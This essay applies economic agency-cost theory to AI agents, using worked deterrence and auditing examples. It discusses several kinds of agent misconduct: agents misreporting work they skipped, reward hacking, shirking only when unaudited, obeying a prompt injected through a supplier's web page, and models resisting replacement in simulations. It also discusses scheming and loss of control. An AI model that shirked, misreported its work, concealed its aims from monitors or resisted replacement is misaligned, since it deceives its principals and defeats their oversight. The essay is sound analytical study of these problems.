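# Agency costs as a model of widespread mild AI misalignment

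## What agency costs are and how the idea applies to AI

Agency costs are all the losses that occur because the party delegating a job (the principal) and the party doing it (the agent) have different aims or knowledge. Economists developed the idea to describe the relationship between shareholders and company managers. It also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with some freedom in how they do them.

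Suppose a firm gives such agents a hundred supplier contracts and asks them to check each one against the agreed prices. The agents mark ninety-eight as complete. For four of those, the agent never opened the annex containing the renewal terms, but wrote a summary implying that it had. Nobody at the firm will notice until a contract renews at the wrong price, which may take months. The firm has probably still saved money over paying staff to read all hundred, and it will probably delegate the same job again next quarter.

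The firm cannot see which pages an agent opened. Economists call this hidden action, and they call the temptation it creates moral hazard. The firm also does not know exactly what kind of agent it has hired or what the agent found while working, which economists call hidden information. The textbook example is a used car sale in which only the seller knows the car's faults.

Much of an AI agent's work stays hidden from its supervisor, even though software ought to be easier to watch than a manager because a computer can log every step. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give reasons for this in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. An agent works from a context window, which holds a limited amount of text, and its supervisor usually receives only the output. Engineers can print out a model's parameters but struggle to work out from them how it computes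 an answer. The model typically composes the explanation for a decision afterwards. Choosing a model raises a similar difficulty. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) point out in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* that a firm adopting a model cannot tell in advance how well its behaviour will match the firm's purposes. The firm can screen candidates with benchmark tests and hostile prompts, or rely on developers' published documentation.

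The most obvious obstacle to checking an AI's work is that reading it takes time. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes workers who become managers of whole teams of AI agents. People who delegate coding to such teams do not intend to review the result line by line, because that would take up much of the time they saved by delegating.

### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

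Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gives the standard account of agency costs. It defines an agency relationship as one in which a principal contracts with an agent to do a job and leaves some of the decisions to the agent. Agency cost is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees that it will not do certain harmful things, or will pay compensation if it does), and the residual loss, which is the value still lost despite both.

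Jensen and Meckling's main example is an owner who manages his own company. If he spends a dollar of its money on a grander office, it costs him a full dollar. Once he has sold 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs him only 95 cents, so he will spend somewhat more on the office. The company's value falls, and if there is no monitoring or bonding, that fall is the residual loss. Jensen and Meckling thought the bigger problem was probably that a manager with a smaller stake would put less effort into finding new ventures, which is harder to see than spending on perquisites.

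They also used "monitoring" broadly, to include budget limits, pay policy and operating rules, whereas Kaltenpoth and Müller count incentives as bonding. The total agency cost is the same however it is divided between the two categories. For AI, it is simplest to count restrictions set beforehand as bonding, and checks on the agent's work during or after the task as monitoring. An AI agent has no money of its own, so its developer or the firm that deploys it pays for both.

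Suppose each unread annex costs the firm $150 on average, so the four lapses cost $600 if the firm takes no precautions.

| Part | In a company | With AI agents | The hundred contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring cost | Auditors examine the accounts | A second model checks outputs, or staff reread a sample | $100 for a script that compares logs with the list of annexes and catches two lapses |
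| Bonding cost | A contract limits what the manager may decide alone | The agent may draft but not sign | $50 in delays, because no agent may confirm a renewal; this cuts the damage per lapse to $100 |
| Residual loss | Ventures the manager never looked for | Skipped steps that no check catches | $200 from the two remaining lapses |

The total is $350, and each precaution saves more than it costs. Having a person reread every contract at $20 each would cost $2,000 and save at most the remaining $200, so the firm accepts those two lapses.

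Jensen and Meckling noted that limits on a manager's powers also stop him from taking some profitable opportunities. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) builds the same trade-off into a model of personal AI assistants. The principal's choices before each task include a verification level from 0 to 2 and a level of tool authority from 0 to 4. Each step of verification adds a fixed charge. The risk of an incident rises with the square of authority, so level 4 carries sixteen times the risk of level 1. But an agent with less authority than a task requires will almost certainly fail.

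Jensen and Meckling would not call the $350 waste, because it is a loss only compared with a world in which obedience is free. They likened complaints about such losses to calling an economy inefficient because iron ore is scarce. But their argument assumes that the person who sets up the relationship bears its costs, and therefore has every reason to keep them down. That assumption can fail for AI agents. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, observe that an agent's purchase can affect rival suppliers, or the safety of workers who use the goods, though none of them took part in the delegation. A firm that counts only its own $350 will spend too little on prevention whenever others bear part of the damage.

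### Cost, rent and slack

Agency cost is the value the principal loses. Agency rent is what the agent gains, beyond its next best alternative, because nobody can fully observe what the agent does. The two overlap but aren't equal. In Jensen and Meckling's example, the manager enjoys his office, so his own welfare falls by less than the company's value does. Part of the lost value goes to the manager as enjoyment, and the rest is wasted.

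Rauba and colleagues use a numerical example to separate lost value from rent. A miner's employer cannot see how hard he works. Hard work raises the chance of finding $2,000 rather than $500 from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage the miner takes it easy, and the expected find is $1,000 instead of $1,500. The missing $500 goes to nobody, although the miner is spared some effort. A $100 bonus for the $2,000 find makes hard work worth his while and raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433. The remaining $67 of the expected find goes to the miner. Some of it repays his effort, and anything beyond that is rent.

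The notion of rent applies less clearly to an AI system, because it is not obvious that the system can enjoy it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to training, defining rent as the part of a model's score that a better measure of quality does not support. In the paper's training runs, quality levelled off while the score kept rising, and the paper interprets the rent as "mostly a transfer". The analogy is loose, because a model's higher score does not in itself make anyone poorer. Users lose when quality falls or when they pay for training that improved nothing. Estimating the principal's loss directly is therefore safer than inferring it from the model's apparent gain.

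Agency slack is the room an agent has to depart from the principal's wishes without consequence, whether or not the agent uses it. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 Indian rupees per order, with a review once a month. A supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before anyone looks. Until the review, the agent had slack on any order under the spending limit. The manufacturer lost money, but the agent earned no rent. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order, whereas the agent repeats the mistake until someone corrects the page or stops the agent.

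If the agent had instead used the firm's computers for work the firm did not want, that would be diversion. The principal would lose the computing time whether or not the agent benefited.

### Mild, chronic and pervasive

An AI system is misaligned when its conduct departs from what its principals want. The misalignment is mild when each instance is small and people can recover from it. Deleting the only copy of an archive is not mild, even though it may take an agent only a second, because nobody can recover the archive.

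It is chronic when it persists because removing it would cost more than it saves, as with the last two contracts. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the basic expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* the extent to which unreviewed errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The expected cost per action is

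*T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)*,

and when *h* is below *c* it is lowest at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), provided that this comes to no more than one. With *β* at 1.5 and harm at 80% of the review cost, the firm should leave only 8% of actions unreviewed. With harm at roughly a third of the review cost, the figure is 78%. Nobody has estimated these parameters in a real deployment, as they say themselves, so the numbers illustrate a shape. The shape is plausible enough: in low-stakes work the cheapest policy leaves most of the output unread, and whatever is wrong with it stays wrong until checking gets cheaper or the agents get better.

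Misalignment is pervasive when it affects a large number of agents. Human clerks have different bad habits, so an inspector who understands one clerk knows little about the rest. Many AI agents, however, may be copies of one model and share the same habits. All four unread annexes might therefore be of the same type, and that type might go unread at every other firm that uses the model. But a developer who finds the fault once can also correct it everywhere.

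### Three sources of the same loss

An agent might have skipped the annex because it could not read it, for instance if the scan was poor. In that case, the agent was unable to do the work and also failed to report the problem.

Or the agent might have picked up a habit in training. Developers train models against a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what they value. If the score rewarded summaries that look complete, the model may have learned to write them regardless of what it had read. Reward hacking means raising the proxy in ways that don't serve the purpose behind it. Darapaneni and colleagues give the everyday example of an agent that is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved.

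The remaining possibility is deliberate shirking, which means giving less effort or care than the principal wants while appearing to comply. In this case, the agent can read the annex and recognizes in its reasoning that the firm wants it read, but skips it because a check is unlikely.

Researchers disagree over whether AI agents have interests of their own in any serious sense. TheoryHub's *Agency Theory*, a reference text, lists divergent interests as a condition for moral hazard, along with unequal information and incomplete contracts. Darapaneni and colleagues say that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, but that losses still arise from incomplete instructions, inputs the principal never sees and hidden action. Rauba and colleagues argue that language models can acquire goals that nobody gave them, and cite simulated settings in which a model learned that it was about to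 be replaced and acted against its principals. These simulations show that the behaviour is possible, but they are weak evidence about how often it happens when an agent is checking contracts.

Agency costs can be counted without settling this, because an unread annex costs the firm $150 whichever explanation is true. Jensen and Meckling held that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, including co-authoring their own paper. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes measuring an AI agent's loss against its mandate, which is what the principal authorised it to do, rather than against task success alone. By that measure, a contract marked "complete" with its annex unread counts as a loss even if the renewal price happens to be right.

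The sources disagree about how AI agents respond to incentives. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an AI agent, which leaves monitoring and bonding. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, more cautiously, call the response to incentives "less clear" and dependent on training. They add that developers can program or train an AI agent's objective, which employers can't do with people. Kaltenpoth and Müller treat that training as the incentive itself, because human raters rank a model's answers and the higher reward for good ones works like a bonus. These views conflict less than they seem to because they concern different stages. Rewards in training shape a model's habits, while a penalty announced at deployment changes its conduct only if the model weighs consequences.

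So the firm needs to know why the agent left the annexes unread. If the agent couldn't read a poor scan, a better scan will help but threats won't. If skipping annexes is a habit, the remedy is to change how training scores the agent, because the firm's audits will find the lapses but not deter them. If the agent is shirking deliberately, the chance of an audit affects its behaviour. The cause also determines what the firm can learn from its checks. With inability or habit, a random sample of twenty contracts gives a fair, if noisy, estimate for the other eighty. But if the agent skips steps only when it expects no check, and can tell which contracts someone will check, the sample will show no lapses and the estimate will be too low.

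### The question behind the subject

Scheming is the extreme case of this, in which a model deliberately hides its aims from its overseers to pursue them later or unseen. In one common picture, the model behaves well until it is strong enough to seize power, and it benefits from concealment only then. Agency theory draws attention to smaller benefits. A model that hides its aims might gain easier credit for work it has not done, extra computing resources, or some influence over its principals' decisions, and never try to seize power.

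If such gains are worth having, models would benefit from concealment in many more situations, even with no prospect of seizing anything. Each case would tend to do less damage, and people could repair it more often. The total harm could therefore be higher or lower. This is a conjecture about incentives, and much depends on whether many small concealments would weaken the checks that people rely on to catch a large one.

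Losses can also cause further losses. Suppose that faulty summaries end up in the files that the next agents work from, so that each dollar of loss causes another fifty cents of loss. The next round adds twenty-five cents, and the total settles at two dollars. The ratio of new loss to old, here 0.5, is called the feedback gain. If the gain is one or more, the total keeps growing, and the result may be loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, replace or stop the agents they rely on. The question for AI agents is what keeps the gain below one. The economist Robin Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagree over whether ordinary agency losses could lead to loss of control at all.

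## Why some shirking survives good incentives and monitoring

Checks cost money and deter only an agent that has something to lose, so a sensible principal may put up with the same small losses from shirking for years. If a firm could check every task for free, it would leave no shirking in place.

### The cheapest way to deter an agent

On a single task, an agent that shirks gains *g*, which may be saved effort or any other benefit of doing the job badly, and the principal loses *L*. The principal checks the task with probability *p*, and each check costs *c*. For now, we assume that a check always reveals shirking and that an agent found shirking loses *F*. The agent knows *p* but can't tell which tasks the principal will check.

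Shirking therefore brings the agent *g* for certain and costs it *F* with probability *p*. The agent has no reason to shirk when

*pF ≥ g*.

Since every check costs money, the principal checks at the lowest rate that meets this condition, *p* = *g*/*F*. Deterrence then costs *cg*/*F* per task on average. If *F* is smaller than *g*, even certain detection won't deter the agent.

Suppose that shirking gains the agent $5 and a check costs $8. The table works out two cases.

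| | Large loss, heavy penalty | Small loss, light penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's loss from shirking (*L*) | $30 | $6 |
| Penalty (*F*) | $50 | $6 |
| Share of tasks to check (*g*/*F*) | 10% | 83% |
| Cost of deterrence per task (*cg*/*F*) | $0.80 | $6.67 |
| Cheaper policy | Deter | Tolerate |

Where the loss is $6, the agent shirks every time, and the principal knows it. Deterrence would cost 67 cents more than it saved. Checking in order to repair the damage would also lose money, because a check costs $8 and recovers at most $6. The loss is therefore chronic, recurring on every task until one of the numbers changes. A small change could be enough, since the principal would start checking if a check cost less than $7.20 or if shirking gained the agent less than $4.50.

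A small loss alone doesn't produce this result. If the agent stood to lose $50 for causing the $6 loss, checking 10% of tasks would deter it, and the principal would willingly pay 80 cents for the checks. The principal tolerates shirking when *L* is less than *cg*/*F*, so the shirking that survives does little damage compared with the cost of a check and carries only a light penalty. In practice, small losses and light penalties tend to go together. An employer who would dismiss a clerk for covering up a large error will rarely dismiss one for skimming an annex, because finding a replacement costs more than the skimming did. Punishing small lapses as heavily as large ones would also give a clerk who had already committed a small one little reason to avoid a large one.

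In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker asked the same question about the law: how many offences should society permit (Becker, 1974)? He assumed that offenders compare the expected benefit of an offence with what else they could do with their time. He then added the net damage from offences to the cost of catching, convicting and punishing offenders, and looked for the policy that minimises the total. In 1965, American police and courts spent about $500 per reported offence among seven major felonies, and about $2,000 per arrest. When enforcement is that expensive, the policy with the lowest total cost leaves some offences unpunished.

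### Where the penalty comes from

The $50 penalty provided most of the deterrence in the cheap case, but a principal can't create such a penalty just by announcing it. An agent without wealth can lose only what the principal has given it or would have continued to give it.

Suppose the agent's pay for a task is $5, which just makes up for the effort of doing it properly, and the agent owns nothing else. The principal can withhold the $5 but no more, so *F* is 5 and deterrence requires a check on every task. To do better, the principal has to add a premium *m*, which the agent keeps unless a check finds shirking. The penalty becomes 5 + *m*, the share of tasks to check falls to 5/(5 + *m*), and the cost of deterrence per task is

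*40/(5 + m) + m*.

The combined cost of checks and premiums is lowest when the premium is about $1.32. The principal then checks 79% of tasks and spends $7.65 per task. That is worth paying to prevent a $30 loss but not a $6 one. So in a one-off job, the principal will tolerate the $6 loss even at the best premium, not just under the light penalty in the table.

The premium is an agency rent, and it goes to an agent that has done nothing wrong.

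A long relationship makes the rent much cheaper. A premium of 50 cents a task adds up to $50 over a hundred expected future tasks, and the agent loses all of it if dismissed. The principal can then check only a tenth of the tasks and spend $1.30 a task in total. At that price, the principal would deter even the $6 loss, provided the agent believed it would lose its job over $6.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, applied this reasoning to a whole labour market. In their model, a worker either makes a fixed effort or none. An employer who catches a shirker dismisses him, and he lives on unemployment benefit until he finds another job. Workers choose not to shirk when

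*w ≥ w̄ + e + e(a + b + r)/q*,

where

- *w* is the wage;
- *w̄* is the unemployment benefit;
- *e* is the effort the job requires, valued in money;
- *q* is the rate at which the employer catches a worker who shirks;
- *a* is the rate at which unemployed workers find jobs;
- *b* is the rate at which jobs end for reasons that have nothing to do with shirking;
- *r* is the worker's discount rate, meaning how much less he values money that comes later.

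The formula follows from the deterrence condition. A worker who shirks saves effort *e* per unit of time but risks losing his job at rate *q*. If having the job is worth *D* more to him than being unemployed, he works properly when *qD ≥ e*, which is the same condition as *pF ≥ g*. A worker with a job is better off by *w − e − w̄* per unit of time, but this advantage fades as unemployed people find work (at rate *a*), employed people lose it (at rate *b*) and the future is discounted (at rate *r*). Hence *D = (w − e − w̄)/(a + b + r)*, and substituting this into *qD ≥ e* gives the wage.

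The rent can be large. In an invented example, the benefit is $10,000 a year and a worker needs another $10,000 to make up for the effort. If the employer could see the effort, a wage of $20,000 would be enough. An unemployed worker takes six months on average to find a job (*a* = 2), jobs end at a rate of 0.2 a year, and the discount rate is 5%. If the employer needs a year on average to catch a shirker, the wage has to be at least $42,500. If the employer needs only three months, the wage can fall to $25,625. Better monitoring saves the firm money here mostly by reducing the rent.

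The necessary wage rises without limit as *a* rises, because dismissal doesn't threaten a worker who can immediately get an identical job. Shapiro and Stiglitz concluded that a market with imperfect monitoring must have some unemployment, because otherwise everyone would shirk. They assumed that all workers are identical, so a dismissed worker carries no stigma. In reality, a bad reference makes the next job harder to find, which strengthens the threat of dismissal at no cost to the employer.

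Shapiro and Stiglitz also mentioned performance bonds, deposits that a worker pays upfront and forfeits for shirking. A bond penalises shirking without requiring the firm to pay a rent, but only if the worker can afford the deposit. Akerlof and Katz found that, without explicit bonds, paying a premium costs the firm less than accepting shirking early in the contract in various stylised cases. A firm that pays the premium still bears an agency cost, but as a rent paid to the worker instead of a residual loss from shirking.

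### Frequent checks, heavy penalties and informative signals

Because deterrence costs *cg*/*F*, doubling the penalty halves the cost. Taken literally, this implies that the cheapest policy is to check very rarely and punish very severely. But Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to changes in the likelihood of punishment than to changes in its severity.

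Becker's model can accommodate that view if offenders have a taste for risk. Suppose an agent has $60 and values money by its square root, so that each further dollar means less to it than the last. Facing a $50 penalty, this cautious agent stops shirking once the principal checks 7.6% of tasks, rather than the 10% in the table. An agent that enjoys gambles, and values money by its square, stops only once the principal checks nearly 16%. Deterring this second agent still costs the principal far less with the $50 penalty, at about $1.25 a task, than with the $6 penalty, at about $6.72.

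Mistaken accusations give the principal a reason for restraint. Suppose a check raises the alarm on 90% of tasks where the agent shirked and on 10% of tasks it did properly. An honest agent now risks the penalty too, so only the difference between the two rates deters. The condition becomes

*p(d − f)F ≥ g*,

where *d* is the alarm rate for shirked tasks and *f* the rate for honest ones. With a $50 penalty, the principal now has to check 12.5% of tasks. An honest agent loses about 63 cents a task on average through false alarms, and it will want that back in pay. If the principal raises the penalty further and checks less, the average stays the same but falls on fewer, unluckier agents. A cautious agent will ask for extra pay to bear that risk.

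When *d* equals *f*, checking is useless at any penalty. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) shows more generally that an extra piece of information lets the principal write a better contract exactly when it reveals something about the agent's action that the results do not. Even noisy information can be worth having.

For the firm with a hundred supplier contracts, a log of whether the agent opened the annex passes this test. The log is informative even if the renewal price turns out to be right, because an agent who never opened the annex can get the price right by luck. The length of the agent's summary fails the test if agents write equally long summaries whether or not they have read the annex. Results from other agents can also pass. If every agent that worked from a poor scan missed the renewal terms, one more miss is little evidence of low effort. Holmström's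 result concerns a single kind of effort, and the problem is harder when a signal covers only part of the job.

### The temptation to stop checking

Once a well-designed policy of occasional checks works, every check finds nothing, and sooner or later someone will ask why the firm still pays for the checks. If the firm stops checking, the agent has reason to shirk again.

Suppose the firm decides afresh on each task whether to check, and a check that finds shirking recovers the whole $30 loss. An $8 check is worth making only if the agent shirks on more than 27% of tasks (8/30). If the agent shirks less than that, the firm stops checking and the agent shirks more, but if the agent shirks more than that, the firm checks every task and the agent stops shirking. The only equilibrium is for the agent to shirk on 27% of tasks and the firm to check 10%. The firm loses an average of $8 a task, ten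 times what it would pay if it had committed to keep checking at that rate. Raising the penalty for shirking lowers the rate of checking but leaves the rate of shirking unchanged.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, found the same pattern in a model of two AI systems that learn together. A solver answers questions and gains from persuasive wrong answers. An auditor earns a reward for catching wrong answers but loses reward for each audit and each false alarm. When the solver's penalty exceeds its gain and the auditor earns more from a catch than it loses by auditing, the only equilibrium mixes some misconduct with some auditing. They add that training will not generally settle at that equilibrium, and they propose adjusting the rewards as the two systems learn.

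A firm can avoid the problem by committing to audits in advance, for instance with a fixed audit budget or an outside auditor. Software makes this easier, because a program that picks one task in ten at random for audit will keep doing so after two years of clean results, as long as nobody switches it off to save money.

### Which levers work on an AI agent

Scholars disagree about how much of this carries over to AI. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues from law and economics that incentive design, monitoring and enforcement have no simple counterparts for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, raise a more optimistic possibility. Most people dislike work, but designers could in principle give an AI agent a reward function that prevents shirking, which would make monitoring and enforcement unnecessary. In terms of the deterrence model, Kolt doubts that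 there is any *F* an AI agent would mind losing, while Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could reduce *g* to zero.

Pay is the clearest example of Kolt's point. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots "don't necessarily care about money". Threatening to withhold a premium wouldn't deter an agent that doesn't care about it. Developers might train agents to value their own funds, and Hadfield and Koh discuss legal regimes in which an AI agent holds assets that a court could seize. Such assets could work like a performance bond. But Kolt, following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, objects that an agent with its own financial interest would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. The principal would be creating the problem that the bond was supposed to solve. For most uses, it seems better not to require a bond or pay a premium.

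Dismissal looks easier, since a firm can often stop an AI agent or switch to another model within minutes, but it is better understood as a way to end a loss than as a threat that prevents one. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, dismissal deters only because the worker prefers having the job to losing it. An AI agent has no such preference by default, and Kolt warns against giving it one, because an agent that values its own freedom has a reason to resist being shut down. The simulations mentioned earlier, in which a model acted against its principals after learning it would be replaced, suggest that this worry has some basis. Kolt adds that even stopping an agent may be impractical when a firm relies on it for high-stakes work.

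Reputation has a similar weakness, because an AI agent may not care about its reputation, though its developer probably does. Kolt cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage and might train their agents with that in mind. Hadfield and Koh consider public records of an agent's past behaviour and ask whether an agent that has broken one contract, perhaps by accident, should be blacklisted permanently. They warn that long records may drive customers towards a few agents with established good reputations, and that agents able to falsify their records could undermine the system. It is also unclear whose record it would be. A clerk remains the same person for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, and the same model can behave differently with another firm's instructions and tools.

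Risk aversion is less of an obstacle in training AI than in employing people. Employees want compensation when their pay depends on luck, which limits how far an employer can tie pay to noisy results. A developer doesn't have to compensate anyone for making training rewards volatile. But rare, enormous penalties are probably still a poor way to train a model. A model learns from the penalties it actually receives, so it has few chances to learn from one that occurs in a single training run out of a thousand. Many training methods also cap how far any one batch of experience can change the model, so a penalty ten times larger doesn't have ten times the effect. The judges' preference for likely punishment over severe punishment is therefore probably sound advice here too, for reasons unrelated to risk preferences.

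Restrictions work regardless of the agent's goals, which makes them the most dependable tool for a firm that rents a model and cannot retrain it. Software permissions can prevent an agent from confirming a renewal, whereas a rule in an employee's contract still relies on the employee to obey it. Hadfield and Koh suggest going further in some fields, by licensing agents that work in law or finance or confining agents to approved platforms. But restrictions can also weaken a firm's incentive to check. Suppose shirking gains an agent $5, a check costs $8 and the penalty is $6. The firm must then check five tasks in six to deter shirking, at an average cost of $6.67 a task. If a lapse would cost the firm $30, it pays for deterrence. If a restriction cuts that damage to $6, the firm does better to stop checking and accept the loss. It saves only 67 cents a task, less the cost of any delays the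 restriction causes, and an agent that used to behave now shirks all the time.

### Cheaper checks

The principal can also try to make monitoring easier, whatever the agent wants. Kolt doubts that people can keep up with agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and some of the agents' work, such as business decisions for an online shop, is hard to judge even with plenty of time. He cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who saw something circular in asking people to oversee systems designed to outperform them. One response is to have other AI systems do the monitoring, but they are agents too and bring their own agency problems.

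But Kolt also grants that AI agents are in some ways easier to observe than people. Designers can make them record their activities automatically. Developers know how they built the system and what data they trained it on. They can also read the intermediate reasoning an agent writes down as it works, though this may not reflect how it reached its decision. Researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible with employees, such as repeating the same task a thousand times and announcing an audit in half of the runs.

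Cheaper checks can make deterrence worthwhile, even with the light penalty. If reading a log costs 50 cents rather than $8, deterring the $6 loss costs 42 cents a task. But the cost of a check also includes the cost of handling false alarms. If a program examines each task for 10 cents but wrongly flags 10% of good work, and a person spends $20 worth of time on each flag, checking honest work costs $2.10 a task on average. Cutting the false alarms to 1% reduces this to 30 cents. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) conclude that regulators' partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence when people must review what the system flags and there are too few of them. The rate of false alarms then matters as much as the amount of monitoring.

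Monitoring also depends on good evidence. *Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five things an auditor must be able to establish to reach a defensible verdict: what the agent did, in what context, whether this complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. If a required piece of evidence is missing, the auditor can't decide the case either way. In a theoretical model summarised by Market Business News, Joshua Gans and Richard Holden (2026) similarly find that random audits deter violations only where evidence of them survives.

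### Changing the agent instead of threatening it

Employers can't change how much their staff dislike tedious work, but developers of AI agents can try to reduce an agent's reward for doing a task badly, because that reward comes partly from training. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of training on human ratings, which can push a model to give a plausible wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know. If the developer changes the scoring to favour an honest "I could not read the annex" over a confident guess, *g* falls. The cost of deterrence falls in proportion, and no deterrence is needed at *g* = 0.

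Agarwal and colleagues tested their adjustable rewards on a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that wrote code while an auditor checked it. They define a coding hallucination as a wrong solution that the model presents as right. Their method produced up to 52% fewer hallucinations than the best alternative they tried. On a separate set of programming problems, it produced 32% fewer than training with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. When they trained the solver alone, it declined to answer almost everything, a failure their method avoided. The results are encouraging, but code is unusually easy to mark as right or wrong, and roughly half of the hallucinations remained. The experiment also changed the model's habits through training, so it provides no evidence that a finished model would respond to a threat of punishment.

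Hadfield and Koh don't claim that designers can reliably set *g* to zero. They compare a reward function to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation in advance, so designers can't be sure what an AI agent has learned to pursue. Hadfield and Koh also cite one study that found language models' choices consistent with maximising expected utility, which would make the models textbook economic agents, and another that casts doubt on whether the models have stable preferences that anyone can steer. If the second study is closer to the truth, a calculation based on a fixed *g* is only a rough guide to what an agent will do next.

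Kolt and the optimists disagree partly about who can control an AI agent and by what means. A firm that rents an agent has little hold over it through pay, dismissal or reputation, and usually can't retrain it. It can restrict the agent, check its work or change supplier. The developer can alter the training and can best see how the model behaves. But the developer doesn't bear the firm's $6 loss, and will spend its effort on whichever faults its customers complain about most. A fault that the developer could easily correct may therefore persist because the loss falls on the firm.

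Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. He says human agents usually fail because of their motives, as when a chief executive puts his own interests before the shareholders', while AI agents often fail because they lack competence. For example, a customer-service agent in an unfamiliar situation might give out wrong information about the company's policy. The agent gains nothing from this mistake, so the deterrence condition holds at any penalty, even zero, but the mistakes continue.

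Checks on such an agent help only by correcting its mistakes. If it makes mistakes on a share *s* of tasks and each mistake loses *L*, a check recovers *sL* on average and costs *c*. The principal should check every task if *sL* is greater than *c*, and otherwise only a sample, to estimate *s*. In the hundred-contract example, the four unread annexes cost the firm an average of $6 a contract, far less than the $20 it would pay a person to reread one. If the agent couldn't read the scans, the firm has to find a check that costs less than $6 a contract, as its log-reading script does for two of the four annexes, or get a better agent.

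## What happens when only part of the work is measured

A check can be cheap and accurate but cover only part of a job. For example, a firm that asks an AI agent to write software can run automated tests, which compare the program's output with the right answer on a set of prepared inputs. These tests cost almost nothing to run and are rarely wrong, but they don't show whether another engineer could understand the code, or what the program does when a customer types something unexpected.

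Suppose the agent divides ten units of effort between tested work, *x*, and untested quality, *y*, and the result is worth 2√(*xy*) to the firm. The table compares this job with one whose value is the sum of its two parts.

| Tested work / untested quality | Value if the parts need each other, 2√(*xy*) | Value if the parts add up, *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 / 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 9.8 / 0.2 | 2.8 | 10 |

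The agent that puts the most effort into tested work produces the least valuable program, because passing the tests is worth little if nobody can maintain the code. The sum suits a job like sorting two unrelated piles of invoices, where an agent that neglects one pile gets more of the other done. If the neglected pile mattered twice as much, the firm would lose the same amount of value with each unit of effort moved. In the software example, the losses grow. Moving the first unit of effort from quality to tests lowers the program's value by only 0.2, while moving the last 1.8 units in the table lowers it by 5.2. A slight bias towards the tests may therefore seem harmless for a long time.

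### Why weak incentives can be best

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991) worked out how a principal should reward an agent when only part of the work is measured. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills tested. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

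In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the agent receives a fixed wage plus a reward α for each unit of measured performance. If the principal can measure only one of two activities, and the agent still does some of the other, the best reward is

*α = (B₁ − kB₂)/(1 + rσ²m)*,

where

- *B₁* is the value to the principal of one more unit of measured effort;
- *B₂* is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort;
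- *k* is how much unmeasured effort the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured effort;
- *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, and *σ²* is the amount of noise in the measure;
- *m* is how quickly the cost to the agent of one more unit of measured effort rises as it adds such effort and adjusts the rest.

The denominator reflects the cost of making the agent's pay depend on luck, which matters less in training an AI. Without the denominator, the reward is *B₁* − *kB₂*, the value of the measured effort minus the value of what it displaces. If a unit of tested work is worth $10, a unit of quality is worth $8, and each unit of tested work displaces half a unit of quality, the reward should be $6. If quality is worth $20, the reward should be zero, even if the tests are perfectly accurate. If quality is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative reward. But an agent can usually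 lower its score without any effort, so rewarding low scores would mostly produce deliberate failures, and zero is the best the principal can do.

Work on the measured part of a task can also improve the unmeasured part. If writing code that passes the tests helps the agent find a cleaner design, *k* is negative and the reward should be more than $10.

Holmström and Milgrom's strongest result concerns an agent who can move attention freely from one activity to another. Their example is a home remodelling contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without these. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus entirely on finishing on time, since nothing else he does earns him extra money. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

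This result relies on the contractor doing some work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will divide that much effort however the principal asks. In the software example, suppose the agent gives six units of effort on fixed pay and splits them evenly, for a value of 6. A bonus for passing tests raises its effort to ten units. If the agent splits them 8/2, the value rises to 8 before the firm pays the bonus. At 9/1 the value is 6 again, so the firm gains nothing in return for the bonus. At 9.8/0.2 the value falls to 2.8, less than the firm got on fixed pay. But if the agent did no work on fixed pay, even 2.8 would be an improvement.

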